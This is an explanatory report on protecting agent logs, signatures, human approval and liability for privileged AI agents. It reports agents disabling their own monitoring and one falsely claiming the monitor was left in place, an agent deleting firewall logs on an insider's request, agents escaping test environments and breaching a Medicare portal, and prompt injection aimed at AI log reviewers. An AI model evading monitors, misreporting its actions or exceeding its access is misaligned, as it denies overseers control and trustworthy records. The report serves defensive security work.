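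## Protecting, keeping and reviewing the logs

A tamper-proof log is hard to build when the agent it covers is also an administrator. Administrator rights on a server normally include the rights to stop the logging service, delete its files, change what it records and reset the clock. The maintenance agent needs only some administrator rights to install patches, but ordinary operating systems tend to grant them all together.

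In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, a malicious insider asked the update agent to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent was able to delete them because it could write to the whole file system. These logs list the connections the firewall allowed or blocked, so deleting them could hide an earlier intrusion. An entry reading "removed old log files: success" would probably not worry anyone, because clearing old files is normal maintenance.

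An agent can destroy logs even when no attacker is involved. Patches often fail because a disk is full, and log files may be among the largest files on a server, so an agent trying to install a patch might delete them to make room. The joint guidance describes a similar shortcut, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts.

### Keeping the agent away from its log

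The agencies recommend isolating agents in enclaves (closed-off parts of a network) "with no write access to logs". Another program must therefore log the agents' actions. In the maintenance example, the management service can record each restart and send the entry to a separate log server. That server accepts new entries but has no command for changing old ones. Its administrators use accounts that work nowhere else, and the maintenance agent does not patch it.

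This arrangement is weaker for entries that start on a machine the agent administers. If a server forwards its entries every 30 seconds, the agent can delete up to 30 seconds of them before they are sent. It can also send false entries, or so many that nobody finds the important ones. The company can prevent such deletions by making the management service wait for the log server to confirm each entry before restarting anything. Work then stops whenever the log server is down, which seems acceptable for privileged actions.

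Control AU-9 in NIST's SP 800-53 requires organisations to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Its optional enhancements include storing logs on a separate system and letting only some privileged users manage them. A company that has adopted these measures for its human administrators has most of what it needs for agents, as long as it keeps agents out of the group that manages the logs.

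The joint guidance also recommends quarantining any request to delete logs until a human reviews and approves it. The storage system should enforce this, because an insider could tell the agent not to ask for approval. The reviewer should see the names and dates of the files as well as the agent's description, which may repeat the insider's wording. Old logs can expire on a fixed schedule without an agent, so deletion requests should be rare enough for people to read them properly.

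Finally, the agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. If the sub-agent reports that it restarted db-05 but the machine's uptime counter shows 40 days, one of them is wrong, and the company can find out which. The monitors need separate permissions as well as separate software. If they all run under the "maint" account, anyone who controls it can disable them all.

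### A hash chain for three entries

Access controls can fail, so the log should also reveal whether someone has changed it. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a 256-bit hash. The symbol || joins two pieces of data, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Nobody has publicly produced two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

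Here is the calculation for three entries from the maintenance job:

```
entry_1 = 22:09:40 ops/maintenance-agent hands 4 servers to ops/restart-agent
entry_2 = 22:10:04 ops/restart-agent restarts web-03 for dana: success
entry_3 = 22:25:00 ops/restart-agent requests restart of db-02 for dana: denied

h_1 = H(h_0 || entry_1)
h_2 = H(h_1 || entry_2)
h_3 = H(h_2 || entry_3)
```

The log stores each entry with its hash. To check an entry, a program joins it to the previous entry's stored hash, hashes the result and compares that with the entry's own stored hash. Someone might change "web-03" to "web-07" in the second entry to conceal which server went down. Whether the check detects this depends on how many of the hashes they also replace.

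| What the attacker changes | Check of entry 1 | Check of entry 2 | Check of entry 3 | Final hash matches a copy of h_3 held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| Entry 2 and h_2 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Entry 2, h_2 and h_3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
| Deletes entry 3 and h_3 | Pass | Pass | Nothing to check | No |

In the third row, the attacker has rebuilt the rest of the chain, and every internal check passes. Rebuilding it takes a fraction of a second because the hash function is public and needs no secret key. A chain stored entirely on one machine therefore gives little protection against that machine's administrator, who can replace the hashes as easily as the entries.

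To detect the rebuilt chain, the company must keep a recent hash somewhere the attacker cannot reach, such as with an auditor or an outside service. A single hash protects every earlier entry. If the log server sends out its latest hash every ten minutes, at 22:10, 22:20 and so on, an attacker can rewrite the restart of web-03 undetected for 9 minutes and 56 seconds, until the next hash goes out. An intruder who takes over the log server at 22:27 can still rewrite the refusal from 22:25 undetected, but any change to the restart will show.

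Another approach is to seal the entries with a secret key that changes every few minutes. The machine derives each new key from the old one, which it then destroys, while a verifier keeps the starting key elsewhere. The intruder who arrives at 22:27 finds only the current key and cannot forge the earlier seals. The logging system on many Linux machines offers this as Forward Secure Sealing.

None of these methods can recover the original text. If the second entry fails its check, the company knows that someone altered it, but needs another copy of the log to learn which server restarted.

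### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

A hash chain is awkward for an outside auditor who wants to verify one entry. Starting from a trusted copy of the latest hash, the auditor needs every entry between that hash and the entry being checked, and may not be allowed to see them.

In a Merkle tree, the log server hashes each entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a || b) || H(c || d)). To prove that the entry with hash b is in the log, the server supplies a and H(c || d). The auditor hashes the entry, combines that hash with the two supplied values and checks that the result matches a root obtained earlier.

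For n entries, the proof needs about log₂ n hashes. If a company's agents complete 1,000 jobs a day and each job produces 29 entries, the log grows by about 10.6 million entries a year. The proof for any one of them takes at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. A similar proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

Certificate authorities publish website certificates in Merkle tree logs so that others can spot any that should not have been issued. A dishonest log server could still keep two trees and show one root to an auditor and the other to a regulator, with valid proofs for each. The auditor and regulator would discover this only by comparing roots. A company that logs its agents only for internal use probably doesn't need a tree. A hash chain with copies of the hash held externally is simpler. A tree becomes worthwhile when customers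 or regulators want to check individual entries.

### Missing and false entries

Hashing protects an entry only after it has been written. If the company has set up logging only in the management service and the sub-agent restarts web-03 from the command line, the log will have no record of the restart, but every hash will still be correct. If a faulty program records "web-03" when it restarted db-02, the hash chain will preserve the mistake and show that nobody has changed the entry since.

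The company can at least detect when recording stops. Each source can send a short entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, so a missing entry raises an alarm. The alarm does not show what the agent did while recording was stopped. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) includes this kind of check in its Logging Reference Architecture, published in August 2026. One question in the document is whether an organisation can tell when its logging has degraded.

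In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that, during internal coding work, had weakened the systems monitoring them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had left the monitor in place. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

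OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be a "benign" form of over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and is trying to make the monitoring harder to disable. The published cases do not show how often the behaviour occurs, because OpenAI has not reported them as a share of all the jobs its agents carry out.

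The monitors in these incidents were there to raise alerts about misbehaviour, not to keep an audit log, but the lesson for logging is similar. An agent that edits software may also be able to edit the monitoring built into that software, and the operator loses the same information whether the agent meant to hide something or merely misread an instruction. The false denial supports the agencies' advice to compare agents' reports with independent records. A monitor that sent a signal every minute from outside the agent's reach would have shown that the denial was false.

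### Clocks

Investigators also need to know when each event happened. A computer clock that runs fast or slow by 20 parts per million, which is fairly typical of cheap quartz, drifts by 1.7 seconds a day and about 52 seconds in a month. Most servers correct this by regularly checking their clocks against a time server. Zorz reports that CISA counts unreliable timestamps among the faults that can make a fully connected log source useless in an incident.

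Wrong clocks can extend permissions as well as confuse investigators. The sub-agent's token expires at 22:20, but a server whose clock is ten minutes behind will accept it until 22:30. An agent with administrator rights could set the clock back, which would make its later actions appear to fall inside a maintenance window that had already closed.

The log server should therefore add its own time of receipt to every entry. If the two times usually differ by less than a second but suddenly differ by ten minutes on one machine's entries, either someone has changed the clock or the network has delayed the entries. A hash chain cannot show which happened, because it establishes only the order in which the log server added entries. Outside copies of the hash help date the entries. If an outside service received h_3 at 22:30, all three entries must have existed by then.

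### How long to keep the logs

Zorz describes a baseline for US federal logs of six months in actively searchable storage and one year in retrievable storage. CISA's architecture is meant to help civilian agencies meet the logging requirements in M-26-14, a White House budget office memorandum, and other organisations can use it as a benchmark. The architecture also distinguishes searchable and retrievable data from immutable data, which nobody can change and which may be needed as evidence.

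Long retention matters more when agents have memory. Suppose the maintenance agent saves the poisoned note in June and follows it in November, but the company notices the damage only in January. If the company keeps logs for six months, it has already deleted the June entry, and the November action appears to have no cause. Under the federal baseline, investigators could still retrieve the June entry from cheaper storage.

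CISA also cautions against treating a security analytics platform as the official record. Such platforms often shorten or reformat events as they arrive. If the company keeps only the processed version, investigators may lack details they need and will have no original to compare it with. Storing everything centrally has similar drawbacks if it strips out context, delays the data or creates a single point of failure.

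Long retention conflicts with the duty to delete personal data, and removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its hash chain. The company can avoid breaking the chain by keeping prompts and documents in separate storage and putting only their hashes in the log. The storage system can then delete the content on schedule, and the chain will still pass every check. Each hash should include a random value that the system stores and deletes along with the content, so that nobody can later confirm a guess at a short text such as a customer's name.

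### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them in their work.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Make the system technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
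| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for the same minimum period, and monitor how the system operates |

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law agreed in 2026, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by existing EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

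Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, and privileged access alone does not make it so. An agent that ranks job applicants will usually be high-risk. A maintenance agent that can delete every server in a company would probably be high-risk only if it served as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, which includes some digital infrastructure.

Article 12 is also general about what the logs must contain. They must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system once it is in use. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. It does not require a separate identity for each agent, a record of delegation or protection against tampering. A provider could therefore satisfy it with logs that would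 be little help in identifying which of two agents restarted web-03.

The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. The duty covers only logs under an organisation's control, so a deployer that rents an agent from another company may hold very little of the record. It should secure access to the rest in its contract, before an incident makes the two companies' interests diverge.

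### Reviewing what the log contains

Nobody can read all of an agent's log. At 29,000 entries a day and ten seconds per entry, the company would need about 81 hours to read each day's entries. The joint guidance acknowledges that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and recommends combining human review with automated analysis.

Simple rules can select the entries that most deserve attention: requests to delete logs, changes to privileges, refused actions, missing signals from a monitor, and differences between an agent's report and the system's record. The agencies want operators to prioritize cases in which a guardrail was triggered or a human reviewer refused an action. Someone other than Dana should review Dana's jobs.

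Rules find only what their writers expected, so a random sample is worth adding. Reading 300 entries takes 50 minutes. If one entry in a thousand is suspicious, a sample of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one, and five daily samples together have a 78 per cent chance. A sample of 300 would almost certainly miss a single fraudulent payment among 29,000 entries.

Reviewing logs the next morning cannot stop a deletion that takes two seconds, so the agencies also recommend monitoring that checks an agent's behaviour against rules or its normal pattern and can pause the agent. A monitor that pauses work more readily will also interrupt legitimate patches more often, so an operator might reserve automatic pauses for actions that are hard to reverse.

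Organisations increasingly use AI models to review logs. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing, because there is so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). If the logs include an agent's inputs, the reviewing model will also read any prompt injection in them, such as one in a supplier's patch notes, and an attacker can address instructions directly to that model.

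According to Zorz, CISA's architecture treats AI outputs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events. It recommends preserving the link between the original record and the model's output, with enough detail to reproduce and challenge the result. Actions with material operational, legal or privacy consequences should remain subject to human review. That limit seems sensible, because some models confidently identified the wrong component as the cause in fault-finding tests.

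### The Key Practices of October 2026

US agencies issued more specific advice after several AI companies' models escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems during the summer. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. The practices below are the most relevant to logs.

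| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, retain and analyse evidence |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

The document lists securing the monitors as a separate item, consistent with its advice to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities in test environments. It also recommends routing any necessary network access through a monitored gateway, which would give investigators a record made outside the agent's own machine. Where possible, organisations should run agents on single-use infrastructure. Operators must then copy the logs off each machine before discarding it.

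Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarises the response stage as gathering evidence and then shutting down the undesired activity. Following that order literally would be a mistake if the agent is deleting databases. A company whose logs are already on a separate server can stop the agent at once and lose only the evidence that was held solely in the agent's working memory.

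NIST and its partners also recommend channels through which affected third parties can report incidents, since a victim may notice an intrusion before the agent's operator does, and they encourage work with independent auditors. Johnson reads their document as warning against relying solely on AI systems for monitoring, but the passage quoted in support is about testing controls before deployment.

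The document is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, with only a note that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. Hale describes a particular focus on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. In its press release of 20 October, the NSA (2026) went further and strongly encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. A company with one maintenance agent could still usefully follow the advice on monitors and evidence.

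The definition of a "control incident" is also narrow. It covers significant actions that compromise the operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. OpenAI's two monitoring cases appear to fit, since a routine coding instruction is not an instruction to weaken monitoring. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so an agent that turned off logging because of poisoned patch notes would fall outside the definition, although the operator would lose just as much of its record. The NSA release describes incidents more loosely, as significant actions outside the user's intent, which could include both kinds of case. An investigator applying the stricter definition needs to know what the agent read before it acted, which a log of its actions alone does not show.

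## Who answers for what an agent does

Accountability for an agent's action involves three separate questions: which component acted, who authorised the action, and who bears the consequences. A complete and well-protected log often provides enough evidence to answer the first two, but the third depends mostly on law and contracts.

### One wrong payment, three answers

In the joint guidance's example, several agents together wrongly approve a payment. One plans the work, another retrieves information and a third carries out the payment. The agencies warn that the organisation may struggle to find the faulty component, explain the outcome, assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance.

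Suppose a company owes a supplier £40,000, and a clerk called Omar tells the planning agent to pay the invoice. The retrieval agent takes the supplier's bank details from an old contract, but the account now belongs to somebody else. The planning agent accepts the details, and the execution agent sends the money.

| Question | Answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Which component acted? | The execution agent paid, but the retrieval agent supplied the wrong account | Messages between the agents |
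| Who authorised it? | Omar authorised paying the invoice, and the finance director had approved the agents' right to make payments | Delegation token, registry and approval records |
| Who bears the consequences? | The company, which still owes the supplier, unless it can recover the money | Contracts, insurance and the law |

Nobody authorised a payment to that account. Omar never saw the bank details but is easy to blame, because no other person's name appears in the payment record. If a vendor had set up the retrieval agent to prefer contracts to recent invoices, the vendor might owe the company compensation despite having authorised nothing.

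### What a signature proves

Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action. That evidence is usually a digital signature. If the execution agent's software signs "pay £40,000 to account 5521", anyone with the public key can later confirm that the matching private key signed exactly those words.

The signature shows that something used the key, not that a person intended the payment. A thief may have copied the key, or an intruder may have got the agent's software to sign. Most often the software will have signed automatically, as designed, without anyone seeing the message. Omar's own signature would be better evidence, particularly if it came from a security key that requires a touch. Even then, malicious software could have displayed one amount and sent another for signing.

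Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party may prove this in any way, including by showing how well the security procedure works. A digital signature is strong evidence under this rule, but the other side can still argue that somebody stole the signing key.

Signatures also need supporting records to be useful years later. A one-hour certificate will have expired long before any lawsuit, so the company must keep a copy of it and independent evidence of when the agent signed, such as an outside time stamp. Without that evidence, someone who steals the key later could sign a false instruction and backdate it.

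A signature's value as evidence also depends on who is in dispute. A supplier can reasonably hold the company to an order that its agent signed, because the company controls the agent and the authority that issued the agent's certificate. The signature is much weaker evidence against one of the company's employees, since any administrator of the issuing authority could have created a certificate in the agent's name.

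### Why mutual TLS is not enough

Mutual TLS, which the agencies recommend "to ensure non-repudiation", cannot do so on its own, because it authenticates a connection but leaves no signed message for a third party to check.

When the maintenance company's sub-agent connects to web-03 using TLS 1.3, the two sides sign only the opening messages. They protect everything they send afterwards, including the restart command, with secret keys that both sides hold. Web-03's software could therefore use those keys to fabricate a restart command that would pass every check a genuine one passes. An auditor who receives the command from web-03's administrator cannot tell which side wrote it.

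Normally the auditor would not have even that much, because both sides discard the secret keys when the connection ends. A saved copy of the opening signature would show that the sub-agent's key was used in a connection, but not what the sub-agent asked for. Many companies also end TLS connections at a shared gateway, which forwards each request with a note naming the caller, so the server behind the gateway never checks the agent's signature.

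Mutual TLS lets the receiving system record a reliable name in its log, which is enough for most internal investigations as long as everyone trusts that log. For disputes between organisations, the joint guidance's separate recommendation to sign authorised commands and instructions is more useful. The signed text should include the action and the target, plus the time and a unique number so that nobody can reuse it. The recipient should store this text with the signature. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard, can sign web requests in this way and can cover the request body through a hash.

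### When a person has to approve

Human approval is supposed to show that a person considered the action, which a signature alone does not. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an agent needs approval. If the agent decided, it might misjudge the risk, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make it skip approval.

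The agencies recommend requiring human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action. They also want checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the network). They advise operators to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. High-stakes actions should require both agreement among several agents and a person's approval, while moderate ones need only the agents' agreement.

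Under these rules the maintenance agent could inspect servers freely, but its four restarts would probably need approval, since a restart is a kind of system reset. The categories still leave a lot to judgement, because a single rule for all restarts will be too strict for web-03 or too lax for db-02. Restarting web-03 takes 74 seconds and does no lasting harm, but restarting db-02 during a backup could corrupt data.

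### Approval fatigue

The consent fatigue that NIST warns about also weakens approvals as evidence. Even if the record shows a human approval for every action, approvals given out of habit do not show that anyone considered the actions. NIST argues that this undermines the accountability and non-repudiation that approval was meant to provide. Habitual approvals may be worse than none, because they shift responsibility to a person who had little real control.

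If the maintenance agent ran on 250 evenings a year and asked permission for each of its 28 inspections, patches and restarts, Priya, who approves the company's changes, would receive 7,000 requests a year. She would receive 1,000 if the agent asked only about the four restarts.

NIST's evidence is an analogy with "MFA bombing", in which an attacker with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one. An attacker got into Uber this way in 2022, after a contractor refused several requests and then accepted one. NIST gives no measurements for agents.

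Research on browser warnings offers indirect evidence. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70 per cent of warnings about insecure connections, while Chrome and Firefox users clicked through no more than about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. False alarms may explain much of the difference, since many sites with faulty certificates are harmless. Most requests from a well-behaved agent will also be harmless, so the person approving them has good reason to expect the next one to be safe too.

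NIST mentions one remedy that AI companies are developing, an approved "flight plan". A person approves the whole job in advance, and the agent asks again only if it needs to depart from the plan. Priya could approve a plan to patch twelve named machines between 20:00 and 23:00, with at most one database server restarting at a time. She would make one decision instead of 28, and would have time to read the plan. The policy decision point must enforce the plan's limits, because an agent that has gone wrong may not notice that it has exceeded them.

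A flight plan works badly when nobody can predict what the job will require. If Priya writes a broad plan to avoid interruptions, the agent again gets excessive permissions. NIST acknowledges that standards for this may not exist yet, though it says good practice is beginning to form. In the meantime, operators can measure how quickly Priya answers requests and how often she refuses them. If she approves every request within two seconds, her approvals are weak evidence of oversight.

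### Agents checking agents

Operators could spare people some of this work by having agents check one another. The agencies recommend several ways to do this, including redundant agents that validate each other's outputs. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such arrangements make teams of agents behave as safely as a single agent.

In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents could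 not meet both targets and had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team of one project manager and eight programmers.

The teams caught fewer cases than single agents did, by about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and by 36 with Opus 4.7. The programmers mostly kept to their own modules, so nobody took responsibility for the finished program. Teams using Mythos Preview tested the complete program less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

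The manager reduced this neglect by naming a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not solve this, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

The next table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over five models. The last column shows the difference that remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

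| Arrangement | Gain, percentage points | Gain after accounting for those behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears in the last column, so the benefit probably came from getting an agent to check the program and act on what it found. The written specification barely changed how often agents tested the program. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in their individual decisions. A language model labelled the behaviours and was given each run's result in advance, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

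The safety lead helped less reliably in other cases. On the sepsis task, its effect was uneven with two of the five models. On a news recommendation task, it helped inconsistently unless the team also had the written specification. On a consulting proposal task, teams using Opus 4.1 scored higher on ethics than a single agent once they had an independent ethics lead. All the models were Anthropic's Claude models.

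These results give reason to doubt that approval by several agents can adequately replace a person's, at least when no agent is responsible for the whole outcome. Letting a safety lead edit everything, as the experiment did, also conflicts with least privilege. An operator could instead let the lead read everything and halt the work but change nothing, although the experiment did not test this arrangement. The operator would still need a responsible person, because a safety lead cannot pay compensation or face a regulator.

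### Developer, vendor, operator and user

The joint guidance divides its advice among developers, vendors and operators. It tells organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but leaves them to decide how to divide it. It does not name users such as Dana among its audiences.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil lawsuits over harm that AI allegedly caused. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

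| Role | Main advice in the joint guidance | Position under AB 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design and build agents with identities, controls and logging | Cannot use the defence |
| Vendor | Develop, deploy and operate agents securely | Cannot use the defence if it developed, modified or used the AI |
| Operator | Deploy and operate agents securely | Cannot use the defence |
| User | None specifically | Cannot use the defence, though an employer usually answers for its employees' work |

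AB 316 removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. Suppose the sub-agent restarts db-02 during a backup and destroys a customer's data. If the customer sues in California for negligence, the company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. The customer must still prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the loss. The company may argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the model's developer shares the fault.

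Six national agencies have told organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly", so an operator will find it harder to argue that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. The guidance is voluntary, but a claimant could use it as evidence of what a careful operator should have known. Both sides could also use the log to show whether the company ignored earlier warnings or the model failed to follow a clear instruction.

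In a small 2024 case, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that AB 316 mostly confirms what many judges would decide anyway.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive puts more of the liability on developers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so an injured person must prove that a defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses, which gives developers a strong reason to keep usable records. Only private individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company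 that loses business data must rely on its contract or on ordinary negligence law. Developers' contracts often cap their liability, which leaves the operator with most of the loss even when the developer was at fault.

### The Medicare breach and the delay in notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Responsibility was unusually easy to assign because OpenAI had developed the model and was running the agent. Even so, the agency didn't hear about the breach for almost three months.

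OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

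| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have heard | 92 |
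| 23 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 96 |

OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done for the first 54 days. It discovered the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it could do only because it had kept records of them. The portal's own logs are very unlikely to have contained the agent's identity, since the agent had not logged in. A victim in this position depends on the operator to identify the agent and report what it did.

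The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account, as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to the delay and to OpenAI notifying the government only through a generic inbox, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and senior officials elsewhere in government did not hear for another nine days. Neither side seems to have had a named person responsible for getting the warning to someone who could act on it.

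OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of the response. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered to Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The company says it has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

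The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the government's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. One of its 18 recommendations is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 in November, but there is no new reporting duty or start date yet, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) therefore goes further than the recommendation, which is only to consider mandatory reporting. The government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia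 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and AI safety legislation may follow in 2027.

The review also calls for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Hacking offences usually require a person who knew that the access was unauthorised, and there may have been no such person in this case. This offence would instead punish the organisation for inadequate precautions against the intrusion, as the UK's Bribery Act already does for companies whose staff pay bribes.

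The effect of a reporting deadline would depend on what event it is counted from. A 72-hour limit counted from OpenAI's discovery would have required notice by about 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, which only better monitoring could have done.

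## How national cyber agencies approach privileged agents

National cyber agencies influence private companies mainly through advice. The Australian Signals Directorate produced the joint guidance of May 2026 with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK, and two US agencies, CISA and the NSA. The guidance carries weight because all of these agencies except CISA belong to signals intelligence organisations, which see attacks that companies don't. But its scenarios are hypothetical, so readers can't tell which of the dangers the agencies have encountered in practice.

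### The joint guidance as a document

The agencies wrote mainly about agents built on large language models, for readers in government, critical infrastructure and industry. They sorted the risks into five categories and gave a scenario for each.

| Risk category | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more rights than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker approves payments through a procurement agent |
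| Design and configuration | The operator sets the agent up badly, for example by checking permissions only at start-up | A support agent relies on out-of-date decisions |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal harmfully, misleads people or obeys an attacker | An update agent deletes firewall logs |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | A planning flaw ends in a data leak |
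| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action or who should answer for it | Several agents approve a wrong payment |

In the structural scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents pass work to one another without strong checks. A small, ordinary bug makes them replan repeatedly until the extra messages and tool calls strain the system and some parts fail. Agents fill the gaps with invented output, which other agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system, compromises another agent and exposes company documents.

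Separate identities would help an investigator reconstruct this failure but would not prevent it, since every agent involved could be genuine. To address it, the agencies recommend plain, standardised tool descriptions, a registry of trusted outside components, and a list of approved tools and versions. They recommend these because agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, favouring persuasive ones, and because an attacker can publish a tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's.

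The categories overlap. The update agent appears under behaviour, but it could delete the firewall logs only because the operator had given it too many rights, which is a privilege risk. If an organisation assigned each category to a different team, each team might assume that another was responsible for the agent.

After describing the risks, the agencies give recommendations for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and note which readers each part concerns. The lists on identity management and on privileges and authentication contain 16 items in total, and the list on monitoring and auditing contains another 14. The agencies don't rank the recommendations by cost or benefit, so a small company with one agent gets little help in deciding where to begin. An appendix of prerequisites is probably the best place to start, because it covers what an organisation should have before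 it runs any agent, including least privilege, expiring credentials and a tested incident response plan.

Nobody has to follow any of this, and the authors accept no liability for losses that result from relying on it.

### Agents within existing security frameworks

The agencies advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems are IT systems that run on ordinary hardware, communicate over ordinary networks and face many of the same attacks, so established principles such as defence in depth (several overlapping safeguards) still apply. A separate AI security programme could also leave gaps, since an attack may start with a prompt and end with a stolen password.

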